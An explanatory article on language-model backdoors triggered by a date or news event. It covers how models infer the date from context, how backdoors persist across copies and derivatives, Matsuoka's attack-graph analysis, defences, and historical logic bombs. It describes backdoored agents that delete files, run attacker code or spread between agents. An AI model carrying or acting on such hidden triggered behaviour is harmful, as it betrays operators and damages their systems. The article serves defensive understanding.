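# Backdoors in AI models that are triggered by a date or a news event

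## What a backdoor trigger is, and how a model learns the date

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that somebody has trained or edited into the model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as usual, so people who test or use it may see nothing odd for months.

Most research on backdoors deals with secret phrases that nobody would type by accident. A trigger can also be a fact about the world, such as the year 2031 having begun or a certain person having taken office. This is a world-state trigger. Nobody has to send it to the model, and it becomes true for every copy of the model at the same moment. But a model processes only text, so a date or a news event can set off a backdoor only if the model can learn of it from that text. Whether it can depends as much on the system around the model as on the model itself.

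### Weights, context and the training cutoff

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Glossary*. How the model continues a text depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a trained model as one specific configuration of billions of these numbers.

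Training produces the weights. In pretraining, the developer has the program predict each next word in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning continues this process on further data, mostly to turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. Anthropic took Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, through both stages. When training ends, the weights stop changing. The developer copies them to as many machines as the service needs, and a copy run two years later still has the same weights.

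A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Models are always used after their cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as that model's cutoff. The model went on sale on September 1, 2026, and Anthropic will not retire it before September 2027. Its successor, Fable 5.2, has the same cutoff, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

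A model's knowledge thins out in the last months before its training data ends, because people keep writing about an event online for years after it happens. Anthropic distinguishes the last date in the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the data at July 2025.

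The context is all the text a model reads when it produces an answer. Anthropic's glossary compares it to working memory, as opposed to the huge corpus the model was trained on. Fable 5.1 accepts a context of up to a million tokens, roughly 555,000 words, so the user's message may be a tiny part of it. The user's message usually follows a system prompt, which is text that the developer or the software adds. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes one that opens every conversation in the company's own apps, and an earlier version of that page gave the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies.

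An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. The model requests a tool in its output, a surrounding program called the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. An agent's context therefore fills up with emails, web pages and command output that its user never typed and may never look at. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) assigns inference and planning to the model, and the prompts, memory, tools, passwords and rules about which actions need approval to the harness.

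### A backdoor as a conditional policy

A policy, in the sense used here, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for each possible context. An ordinary model has one policy. A backdoored model behaves as if it had two and a switch between them:

$$
p(a \mid c) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{hidden}}(a \mid c) & \text{if } T(c) = 1 \\
p_{\text{normal}}(a \mid c) & \text{if } T(c) = 0
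\end{cases}
$$

Here *c* is the context and *a* is an output, which may be a sentence or, for an agent, an action such as deleting a file. The probability that the model produces *a* given the context *c* is *p(a | c)*. The trigger *T* is a yes-or-no test on the context that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The two policies on the right are the behaviour the backdoor's author wants to conceal and the behaviour everybody expects.

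The formula is a shorter version of Matsuoka's, which splits the context into the current conversation, the agent's surroundings (retrieved documents, descriptions of tools) and its stored memory, and adds the state of the harness as a fourth term. He needs the finer division because a similar two-branch behaviour can come from outside the weights. For example, a line that an attacker adds to an agent's memory file can make a clean model act one way until some condition holds and another way afterwards. Here, "backdoor" refers only to behaviour in the weights. Matsuoka notes that such behaviour can come not only from the original developer but also from outsiders who contaminate training data, and from people who modify a finished model and pass it on. The harness also matters for backdoors in the weights, because it limits what the hidden policy can do. An agent without permission to delete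 files will not delete any, whatever its weights encode.

The formula describes behaviour, and the weights should not be expected to contain a literal "if" statement. The switch can be hard to see even inside the network. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining that makes the model change from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to identify which language the model's internal signals represented after the phrase had appeared. Through the middle and later layers, the classifiers still identified the language as English, although the signal that would produce the French was already there.

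### Failing to fire, and firing too soon

Training gives a model only an approximation of the condition *T* that its author intended, so the model can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of cases where *T* holds but the hidden behaviour does not appear. The false activation rate is the share of cases where *T* does not hold but the hidden behaviour appears.

Papers on backdoors often report two figures, attack success rate and clean accuracy. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user when the prompt starts with a short meaningless phrase. Here, the attack success rate is the fraction of prompts with the phrase on which the model agrees with the wrong suggestion, and it is near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is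 the fraction of prompts without the phrase that the model answers correctly, and it stays at about 0.88 if the backdoor is stealthy.

Clean accuracy is a poor stand-in for the false activation rate. The missing 12 percent is mostly a small model's ordinary mistakes, and a backdoor that misfired once in a thousand prompts would not change a figure reported to two decimals. But if copies of a model handled a million conversations a day, one misfire per thousand would mean a thousand incidents a day, each of which somebody might notice. A trigger set for a date one year ahead would have to go unnoticed through 365,000 of them. Matsuoka accordingly lists few accidental activations among an attacker's aims, along with success when the trigger is present and normal usefulness when it is absent.

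A fixed phrase should keep both errors small, since a string of characters is either in the context or not. Conditions that depend on meaning are less clear-cut. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts older attacks, which relied on rare tokens, with attacks that respond to what a text is about. In one test case from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the backdoor activates only when a user who works for the US Department of Justice asks for a position on policy. A policy question from anyone else should get an ordinary reply, and so should any other question from a Justice Department employee. A trigger based on meaning is most likely to misfire on near misses like these.

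Many texts mention a trigger date without showing that the date has arrived. For example, a novel set in 2031 and a mortgage repayment schedule can both contain the year 2031 even if they were written years earlier.

### A phrase somebody sends, a fact that arrives by itself

Suppose a model that summarises documents in English has a backdoor that makes it write in French whenever the words "violet anchor tide" appear in its context. To switch ten thousand copies to French, the backdoor's author has to get those words into ten thousand contexts, by email or on web pages that the copies happen to open. If the backdoor is instead triggered by any date from January 1, 2031 onwards, the author doesn't have to send anything, because every copy whose software writes the date into its context will switch to French that day.

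The standard definitions are written with trigger phrases in mind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *trojan* as a modified model that turns harmful "upon a signal from an attacker", and requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation so that users do not grow suspicious. Its entry for *backdoor pattern* gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image-recognition model assign the label the attacker wants. A date fits these definitions badly because the attacker sends no signal and the trigger is rare only until the date arrives. After that, it may be present in most of the model's conversations.

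In exchange, the attacker gives up the ability to choose victims and timing after training. Someone with a secret phrase can use it on one victim, wait for a better moment or never use it. A date chosen during training applies to everyone, and the attacker cannot cancel it without changing the copies of the model or the text they receive.

Researchers have been moving away from single-phrase triggers for some time. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces hidden Trojans in neural networks back to 2013 and cites newer work in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered over a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model. Matsuoka's list of trigger classes includes "temporal or deployment indicators", the language or organisation a text comes from, and the particular tools an agent has. According to the LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, work on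 poisoned training data still assumes one very specific phrase and so neglects the rapid growth of models' situational awareness, which is their ability to use information about their own circumstances. The current date is an obvious example of such information.

### The weights have no clock

An ordinary program can read its computer's clock, but a model's weights are a fixed set of numbers. The calculation that turns a context into an output takes in no information about the outside world except what is in that context. This is why the trigger in the formula is *T(c)*, a test on the context. A date-triggered backdoor in the weights therefore responds to text that indicates the date, not to the date itself. A copy of the model whose context has no hint of the date will behave on January 1, 2031 just as it did the day before, while a copy given a false date of 2031 may fire today.

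When a model is asked the year and its context does not contain it, the model answers from its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models place the present within about a year of the end of their fine-tuning data. This estimate does not advance after training, so without a date in its context, a model with a 2026 cutoff running in 2031 would still tend to answer with a year close to 2026. Putting a different year in the system prompt usually changes the answer.

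A model also cannot see how much time has passed between messages. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,864 conversations between users and agents, each ending in a question that the agent could either answer from an earlier tool result or check again. They varied how much time passed before the last question and asked people which choice was better. Without timestamps in the messages, the models scored about 50 percent, the same as random guessing. With timestamps, none scored above 65 percent. The models needed a clock reading in the context to react sensibly to elapsed time, but it was far from enough. These results are limited evidence about backdoors, because the models had not been trained for the task. A backdoor's author would train a model to react in one specific way, and Cheng and colleagues got better results from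 targeted training than from prompting.

A model often gets the date from a line of text that the software adds without showing it to the user. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows OpenAI's GPT-5.1 giving the correct date in reply to a prompt that does not contain it, because the company's servers insert the date. An agent can also bring the date into its context by running a command that prints the time or by opening an email with a date in the header.

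Models can also learn about recent news from their context. An OpenAI help page advises developers to supply current information about events after a model's cutoff. Sometimes the model's own developer supplies it. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison compared two of Anthropic's system prompts and found that the one for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this. The line was gone from the prompt for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff. The training data for Claude 4.6 ran until August 2025, seven months after the inauguration, so a model can need to be told about an event that happened before its cutoff.

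Two copies of the same backdoored model can behave differently on the trigger date. One runs in an app that writes the date at the top of every conversation, so its backdoor can activate. The other runs on a laptop with an empty system prompt and no internet connection, so nothing in its input shows that the date has arrived.

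## The argument that many copies could act at once

If one copy of a backdoored model switches to its hidden policy on January 1, 2031, every other copy whose context contains the date may do the same. The argument that this could cause widespread harm has six premises:

1. Many deployed copies carry the same hidden behaviour.
2. The trigger reaches them within a short time.
3. They recognise it.
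4. Nothing has exposed the backdoor earlier.
5. The copies hold permissions that let them do harm.
6. Backups and replacements fail too.

If all six are true, many systems do harm at about the same time, and their operators cannot quickly undo it.

Each premise, if false, weakens the conclusion in a different way. If only a few copies have the backdoor, the harm is local. If the trigger reaches the copies over several weeks, synchrony (the share of backdoored copies that become active within a given period) is low, and everyone else learns of the problem from the first failures. If many copies receive the date but do not react to it, fewer do harm. If a tester finds the backdoor in 2029, the developer can withdraw the model before the date. If the copies have no tools, they can produce only text. If owners have clean backups and a sound replacement model, they may lose a few days of work,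 but they keep their data.

Most of the premises can also be partly true. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents on backdoored weights. Its software gives the date to 600 of them, 500 of those react, and 50 of the 500 have permission to delete files on shared storage. Then 50 agents do serious damage, and its extent depends on what they can reach.

The fourth premise is more plausible than it may sound, because a backdoored model behaves normally in tests that lack the trigger. Safety training may not help either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

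### One set of weights in many places

All copies of a model have the same weights, so a backdoor in one copy is in every copy. The same is true of an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Two people who load the same adapter onto the same base model get the same combined weights.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread further because other people build on them. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, hosts more than 3 million public models. More than 170,000 models derive from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Alibaba itself counts over 300,000 derivatives of more than 460 open models, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adapters rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, according to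 *The ATOM Report* (2026).

None of these sources reports a backdoor in Qwen. The figures give a sense of how far a backdoor in a popular model could spread, but they overstate it, because the derivatives come from hundreds of different Qwen models and a backdoor in one would reach only that model's own descendants. Still, use is concentrated in a few models. Six Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report*, though a download is not the same as a running copy.

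A derivative may also lose the backdoor, because further training changes the weights. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. After researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55 percent, against 91.68 percent for a model without the backdoor, so its accuracy would have given whoever fine-tuned it no reason to suspect a backdoor.

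Other measurements of how well backdoors survive later training vary widely. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), existing backdoor methods lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of later training, although a method designed to persist did better. Matsuoka describes an experiment on agents in which the backdoor generally kept working more than 90 percent of the time after clean fine-tuning. Identical copies therefore satisfy the first premise completely, while how far derivatives satisfy it depends on the backdoor and on what people did to the model afterwards.

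It is still an unproven assumption that models from different developers could share a backdoor. The best evidence for it comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They contaminated 0.1 percent of a set of 100 billion tokens of web text, trained models on it from scratch, and then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. Like a date, such a path can appear in a model's input without anyone deliberately sending it.

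When the trigger was present, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. A model less than half that size did so on 51.9 percent of them, and the smallest model on 13.1 percent. None of the poisoned models produced the command on a standard set of ordinary requests.

The attacker in this scenario knows nothing about the developer's model or training methods and only puts text on the public web. Since many developers collect training data there, the same text could end up in several companies' models. But Hu and colleagues used one corpus and one training pipeline, so they did not test whether the text would contaminate the models of all developers, even those with different filters. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that most people use. A rate over 32 attempts is also weak evidence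 that many copies would act at once. An agent that acts on the trigger in one attempt in twenty will probably do so at some point during a busy week, but perhaps not on the first morning.

### Correlated failure

Engineers commonly protect a service by running spare machines, which works if the machines fail independently. If 1,000 machines each have a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day, one fails per day on average. The probability that more than ten fail on the same day is about one in 104 million, so an operator with ten spares would run short roughly once in 285,000 years.

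Now suppose that the 1,000 systems share one trigger, and that the trigger appears on any given day with probability 0.001. The average is still one failure per day, but it now consists of 999 quiet days in every 1,000 and one day on which everything fails. The probability of such a day within a year is about 31 percent. With *N* = 1,000 systems and a daily probability *p* = 0.001, the standard deviation of the number of failures per day, a measure of how far a typical day strays from the average, changes as follows:

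$$
\sigma_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{Np(1-p)} \approx 1
\qquad
\sigma_{\text{shared}} = N\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 32
$$

Ten spares are no help here, and neither are a thousand if they run the same weights.

A date trigger is worse than this calculation suggests, because it isn't random. The probability of failure is close to zero every day until the date and may be close to one on the date itself. Systems with a date-triggered backdoor could easily run for 1,000 days without a failure, which the 1,000 independent systems would almost never do. An operator who estimates the risk from past failures would therefore conclude that it is very low.

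The general problem is called algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the theory that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears.

Buying models from several providers may give less protection than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts, so a count of providers can overstate how different the models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work finding that models that share components are more likely to give correlated outputs. This evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, though, and two models can get the same exam question wrong without having any hidden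 behaviour in common.

### Matsuoka's attack graph

Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN published the most detailed analysis of the whole argument in August 2026. He calls the scenario "Order 66", after the order in the *Star Wars* films that makes soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders. Matsuoka asks which conditions must all hold at once for something similar to happen with AI agents, and which combinations of controls would prevent it.

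He distinguishes three routes by which a dormant condition can reach many agents:

- Before release, somebody builds it into a model, an adapter or an add-on that many people then install. A later broadcast triggers it.
- After release, clean agents pick it up from a shared memory, a configuration file or a document that they retrieve, and a later message activates it.
- One infected agent passes it to others, as a computer worm does.

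A backdoor in the weights uses the first route, and a date trigger makes the broadcast unnecessary.

All three routes lead to what Matsuoka calls the common destructive core, which consists of six conditions. A malicious rule is present (*I*), it survives until needed (*D*), something activates it (*T*), the agent can take an effective action (*A*), an important target lies within the reach of that action (*W*), and detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage (*U*). If *∧* means "and" and *∨* means "or", his formulas combine to:

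$$
\Omega = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U \wedge \big[(R_I \wedge R_T) \vee (R_S \wedge R_T) \vee R_P\big]
$$

Here *Ω* is the disaster. Each *R* term means that something reaches enough agents: the rule through a release (*R<sub>I</sub>*), the rule through later contamination (*R<sub>S</sub>*), the trigger (*R<sub>T</sub>*), or the worm (*R<sub>P</sub>*). Every term is either true or false. Matsuoka does not multiply probabilities, because the available studies measured success in different ways and in different environments.

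He uses the formula to find the smallest sets of controls that block every route. Preventing any one of the six core conditions is enough. Otherwise, a defender has to keep the attack from reaching many copies, either by stopping both the trigger and the worm, or by checking releases, controlling what gets written into agents' memories and stopping the worm. Blocking only the trigger would not stop the worm, and checking only the releases would miss agents that pick up the rule later.

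If the only concern is a date-triggered backdoor in the weights, the worm and the contaminated memories are no longer relevant. Withholding the date from the model would then be enough to keep the backdoor from triggering, as long as no other text reveals the date.

Some of these controls are much easier to enforce than others. To rule out *I*, *D* or *T*, a defender has to establish what a model with billions of weights will do under untested conditions. Ordinary software outside the model can restrict an agent's actions and file access and protect the backups, and it can refuse a request without judging why the model made it. Matsuoka therefore puts most weight on permissions and recovery, the fifth and sixth premises.

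### Permissions

Matsuoka compares four arrangements that give an agent different powers:

| Arrangement | What an activated backdoor could do |
|---|---|
| A local chat model without tools | Produce misleading text, or persuade a user to disclose something |
| An agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with a disposable workspace | Destroy files in the workspace, until the operator rolls it back |
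| Many networked agents with shared memory, broad tools and common passwords, and no separate recovery system | Cause destruction across all of them, and reinfect the ones the operator repairs |
| The same network with signed releases, minimal permissions and unchangeable backups | Cause an isolated failure |

Text alone can still do harm. A thousand chat models that all start giving bad medical advice on the same day would be serious, and a programmer might copy faulty code from a chat window into a working system. But a person has to act on the output before it causes damage, and some of those people will notice the problem.

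In most experiments on agents, the harmful action depends on access the agent already has. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted backdoors in two small coding models and studied the attack with Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three widely used harnesses. One of the hidden behaviours deletes the agent's working directory and ends the task. How much is lost depends on whether the directory is a temporary copy or the only copy of a week's work.

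In November 2026, Microsoft published Lazarus, a technique for making an AI agent download and run an attacker's code when a trigger appears. To do this, researchers edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a model, without any retraining. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a change of date could be the trigger. The code would run with whatever permissions the agent already held. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a test that used an error message instead. The agent worked normally on a faulty server for three turns, and the backdoor activated when the server refused a connection.

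Microsoft advises operators to give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in sandboxes, limit outgoing network traffic and ask a person to approve high-impact actions. Limiting outgoing traffic would also have stopped the harm that Hu and colleagues studied, since the agents had to fetch a script from the attacker's server.

Matsuoka reports an experiment with such limits on OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, in which a single message infected an agent and spread from there to others. The whole attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials. Running the agents in temporary sandboxes reduced this to zero, while the most specific written warning in the prompt only reduced the success rate from 65 to 37 percent. The study tested a worm, not a date trigger, but a sandbox works the same way whatever prompted the action. The limit has to be outside the model, because a backdoored model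 may ignore a list of forbidden actions in its system prompt.

The same study examined 82 public OpenClaw configurations. The sandbox, which is off by default, was not switched on in any of them. Restrictions also limit what agents can do. One design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data completed 67 percent of the tasks in a standard test of agents. The fifth premise is therefore probably true for many real systems, though it is false for a carefully built one.

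### Backups and replacements

Matsuoka says that good recovery stops the first deletion on the first machine from becoming permanent or spreading across the whole organisation, but does not undo that deletion.

Backups fail if the agents can reach them. An agent that administers a company's cloud storage may hold the password that also controls the backups, and then an agent with a backdoor can delete both. Matsuoka recommends separate accounts for backups, storage rules that no agent can use to expire old copies in bulk, and at least one copy that is offline or under separate administration. For an organisation with such a copy, the sixth premise is false for its own files. But the organisation cannot take back a password or a customer list that an agent has already sent out.

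The most natural repair, restoring the agent itself from a backup, also fails against a date trigger. A copy restored from last month's backup has the same weights, and the date is still later than January 1, 2031, so the backdoor fires again as soon as the software supplies the date. The operator has to install weights from before the backdoor, use a different model or keep the date out of the context. If the trigger were a secret phrase, deleting the email that contained it might be enough.

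The company behind a hosted model can replace the weights for all its customers at once, but nobody can do that for downloaded copies. Matsuoka compares withdrawing a backdoored model to patching widely used software, except that derivatives and offline copies may stay in service. Someone who switches from one fine-tune to another may find that both descend from the same base model, in which case the replacement could also have the backdoor, perhaps in the weakened form that *MetaBackdoor* measured.

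For the first hours, Matsuoka advises revoking the agents' passwords, cutting their external connections, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines. These steps don't require finding the trigger and should also work against a date trigger, but only if people or ordinary software can carry them out. A company that has handed its emergency response to agents running the same model may have a problem.

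### Demonstrated parts and an undemonstrated chain

The most serious objection to the argument is that nobody has shown the whole scenario working from beginning to end. Researchers have demonstrated most of the steps separately, each with its own models and test environment. If five steps each worked independently 90 percent of the time, all five would work together only 59 percent of the time. The real figure could be much lower, because a backdoor that works in one laboratory's test environment may fail in another's.

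Matsuoka agrees with much of this. He grades the evidence for each link in the chain: A for a controlled experiment, B for a weakness that researchers observed in a real product or released model, C for a confirmed incident outside the laboratory, and D for a hypothesis. Even if every link had a C, the whole chain would get a C only if a single real case included every link.

| Link | Controlled experiments (A) | Real products and incidents (B, C) |
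|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour in the weights | Agents that take harmful actions when a trigger appears | No confirmed case in a released model |
| Hidden rule in an agent's memory or settings | Contaminated memories that steer later actions | Malware that wrote itself into the settings of coding agents, May 2026 (C) |
| Wide distribution | A message that spreads from agent to agent | A destructive instruction in an official Amazon Q extension, July 2025 (C) |
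| Activation by text that arrives | Emails that an assistant retrieves and then obeys | A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with no known attacks on customers (B) |
| Use of an agent's permissions | Agents that read stored data and send it out | Malware that tried to use installed coding agents to find sensitive files, August 2025 (C) |
| The complete chain | None | None |

The Amazon case came closest to the scenario. An attacker got an instruction to wipe local files and cloud resources into an official release of a coding assistant, and only a syntax error kept it from doing damage. But the instruction was in the extension, not in the model's weights, and it had no dormant period. Matsuoka reviewed the public record up to August 5, 2026, and found no case that completed the chain. Pogorelec reports that, as of November, Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the Lazarus technique either.

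One reply is that some experiments now test several steps together. Hu and colleagues started with contaminated web text, put the model through a realistic training process and produced an agent that issued a harmful command. This does much to answer the worry that a backdoor would disappear between the training data and the finished agent. But they tested only single agents, with no shared trigger date and no attempt at recovery.

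The lack of public cases is also weaker evidence against such backdoors than it looks. Dave Banerjee, writing about sabotage in general, points out that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about, because victims prefer to keep quiet and attackers have no reason to speak. A backdoor set to trigger in 2031 would also have caused no incidents by 2026. But if the record would look the same whether or not such backdoors exist, it gives no reason to believe they do, and the argument only describes what could happen.

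The objection succeeds against the six premises as a forecast. It is much weaker against using them to decide how to set up a system, because the recommended controls are worth having anyway. Preventing an agent from deleting backups helps protect against a hidden backdoor, a malicious email or an ordinary mistake. Matsuoka suggests testing such controls by building a system with one absolute barrier, such as a backup that no agent can reach, and letting capable models try to get around it by combining the tools they do have.

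## Date-triggered malicious code in ordinary software

Ordinary programs have acted on hidden dates for more than thirty years, but nobody has confirmed a case of an AI model doing so. The hidden code is usually called a logic bomb. NIST's glossary defines a logic bomb as code that someone deliberately puts into a program to do something malicious when certain conditions are met. The condition can be anything the program can check, such as a date, a file or a database entry.

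A logic bomb consists of instructions, not weights, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here. But logic bombs are the closest precedent for hidden behaviour that begins on many machines at once.

### Michelangelo and CIH

Michelangelo was a virus for early personal computers. On March 6 of any year, it overwrote the records a PC needs to start up and find its files, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that tracks computer security problems. Researchers first detected it in mid-1991, so March 6, 1992 was the first trigger date anyone could prepare for. Some copies came from reputable suppliers. The PC maker Leading Edge shipped up to 500 infected computers, and Intel found the virus in 839 packages of its own network software.

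*Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) collects news reports from the weeks before March 6, the day the Michelangelo virus was set to trigger. John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, estimated that five million computers had the virus. An expert at Hamburg University estimated that 25 percent of computers in the United States had it. On March 6, McAfee estimated that the virus had hit "at least 10,000" computers. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th*, the virus spread to only a few thousand machines. These are all estimates, but AT&T counted the PCs on which the virus erased data and found two out of roughly 250,000.

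Most of the five million infections probably never existed. McAfee said the damage was low partly because people had taken precautions. Many had, and the software company Symantec said more than 250,000 users had obtained its free removal program. But precautions can't explain AT&T's result. If a quarter of its PCs had carried the virus, the clean-up would have had to reach 99.997 percent of those 62,500 machines.

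CIH, a virus written by a Taiwanese student, did far more damage with far less advance publicity. On April 26, the anniversary of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, it tried to erase the hard drives of Windows 95 and 98 machines and overwrite the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a PC. CBS News' *Chernobyl Virus Infects Asia* (1999) reported 300,000 damaged computers each in Turkey and South Korea, but only 70 infected ones in the United States by midday.

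The worldwide totals are less reliable. Linux Today's *Chernobyl virus wipes out Windows computers worldwide* quotes a Washington Post report of more than 600,000 affected computers and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That count is close to the sum of the two national figures and may come from them. Tom's Hardware's *Chernobyl virus turned 27 today, and it could brick your PC* (2026) gives 60 million infections and $40 million in damage, which is less than a dollar per infected machine. By every account, the virus hit at least hundreds of thousands of computers.

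The condition contained no year, so it was met again every April. According to the security company Kaspersky, the South Korean communications ministry had received about 2,000 reports after the third activation.

### Shamoon and the South Korean wipers

A wiper is a program that destroys data and usually leaves the computer unable to start. The Shamoon wiper contained a fixed date and time, August 15, 2012 at 11:08 a.m. in Saudi Arabia. Prince (2012), in *Researchers Say Shamoon Possibly Linked to Attack on Saudi Oil Company*, reported that a group calling itself "Cutting Sword of Justice" gave the same time for its attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The group claimed to have destroyed 30,000 computers. Aramco also put the number of affected workstations at about 30,000, in a statement reported in Oil Review Middle East's *Saudi Aramco restores network after virus attack*.

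Cyber Law Toolkit's *Shamoon (2012)* describes erased data on three-quarters of the company's PCs and a shutdown of its internal network, while oil production continued as before. In Kaspersky's *Shamoon The Wiper*, analysts found that the dates matched exactly but could not definitively confirm that Shamoon was responsible.

The South Korean attack hit banks and television broadcasters at about 2 p.m. on March 20, 2013. It affected some 48,000 computers, servers and cash machines, according to the official investigation (PRI, 2013). The attack hampered banks for two to five days, according to CBS News' *South Korea says North Korea behind computer crash in March*, though officials said it had compromised no bank records. Staff at the broadcasters could not log on to their news systems for several days, but programmes stayed on the air.

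Accounts of how the attack started differ. PRI reported that the attackers had planted the code months earlier and triggered it with a command. US-CERT's *South Korean Malware Attack* (2013) lists a fixed execution date and time among the malware's common features, but warns that reports about it were "varied and inconsistent". Dell SecureWorks' *Wiper Malware Threat Analysis* (2013) examined three samples of the wiper. Only one checked the date, and it waited until 2 p.m. on March 20 by the computer's own clock. The other two started as soon as somebody ran them.

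SecureWorks also examined the program that installed the wiper. Its timestamp gives a build time of 1:07 p.m. that day, less than an hour before the attack. Timestamps can be forged, but if this one is genuine, the attackers spent the months of preparation gaining access to the networks and delivered the destructive program just before the attack. The Korean government said that they had distributed it through a patch management server, which normally sends out software updates. Attackers who control a trusted channel that reaches thousands of computers within an hour can synchronise an attack with or without a date in the code.

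### Packages with dates in 2027 and 2028

Programmers assemble much of their software from packages that strangers publish in online libraries. In November 2025 the security company Socket reported nine malicious packages in NuGet, the library for Microsoft's .NET platform (Pandya, 2025, *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*). Someone using the name shanhai666 had published them in 2023 and 2024. Nearly all of the code worked as advertised, mostly helping programs connect to databases, and the malicious part was about 20 lines among thousands.

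At each database query, the packages compare the computer's clock with a stored date, which is August 8, 2027 in one package and November 29, 2028 in several others. Once a package's date has passed, each query has a 20 percent chance of shutting down the whole application without an error message.

The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, is for programs that control industrial machinery. Unlike the others, it can shut a program down as soon as it is installed, and it stops doing so on June 6, 2028. After a delay of 30 to 90 minutes, it also makes 80 percent of the commands to the machinery fail silently.

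The nine packages had 9,488 downloads. The number of affected machines could be lower or higher, since one developer can download a package many times, and a single download can end up in a product that runs on thousands of computers. The packages have caused no date-triggered damage so far because the trigger dates have not arrived. NuGet has since removed the packages, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*, but this does not remove them from programs that already contain them.

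Pandya thinks the long delay would have made an investigation nearly impossible. A developer who installed a package in 2024 may well work elsewhere by 2028, and random crashes look like ordinary faults. A company that chose a backdoored model years before its trigger date would face the same difficulty.

### A condition tied to a person's job

Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio, began to sabotage its systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes one piece of his code, which would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's register of user accounts.

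On September 9, 2019, the company put Lu on leave and asked him to hand in his laptop. The code activated and locked out thousands of users around the world. Together with his other sabotage, it cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Lu presumably wanted the code to respond to his dismissal, but it checked a database entry. It activated weeks before his employment ended in October, and if the company had dismissed him and forgotten to disable the account, the code would not have activated at all. The code could detect his dismissal only through its trace in one system, just as a model can learn of an event only from text.

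### How closely together the machines acted

Copies of a malicious program that share a trigger date can still activate at different times, depending on when each one checks the date. Michelangelo checked the date at startup, which is why columnists told people they could leave a computer running from March 5 to March 7. CIH did its damage when the first infected program started. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Chernobyl Plus 7 Years* describes a bakery accountant who came in to finish a monthly report. When her computer failed, she switched on the others in the office, and all ten failed as well.

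The Korean sample with the date check was much more precise, because it was already running and only had to pause until 2 p.m. With the NuGet packages, by contrast, each query has a 20 percent chance of crashing the application, so it lasts five queries on average. Pandya estimates that an online shop with 100 queries a minute would crash in about three seconds. A program that queries its database once a week would last about five weeks.

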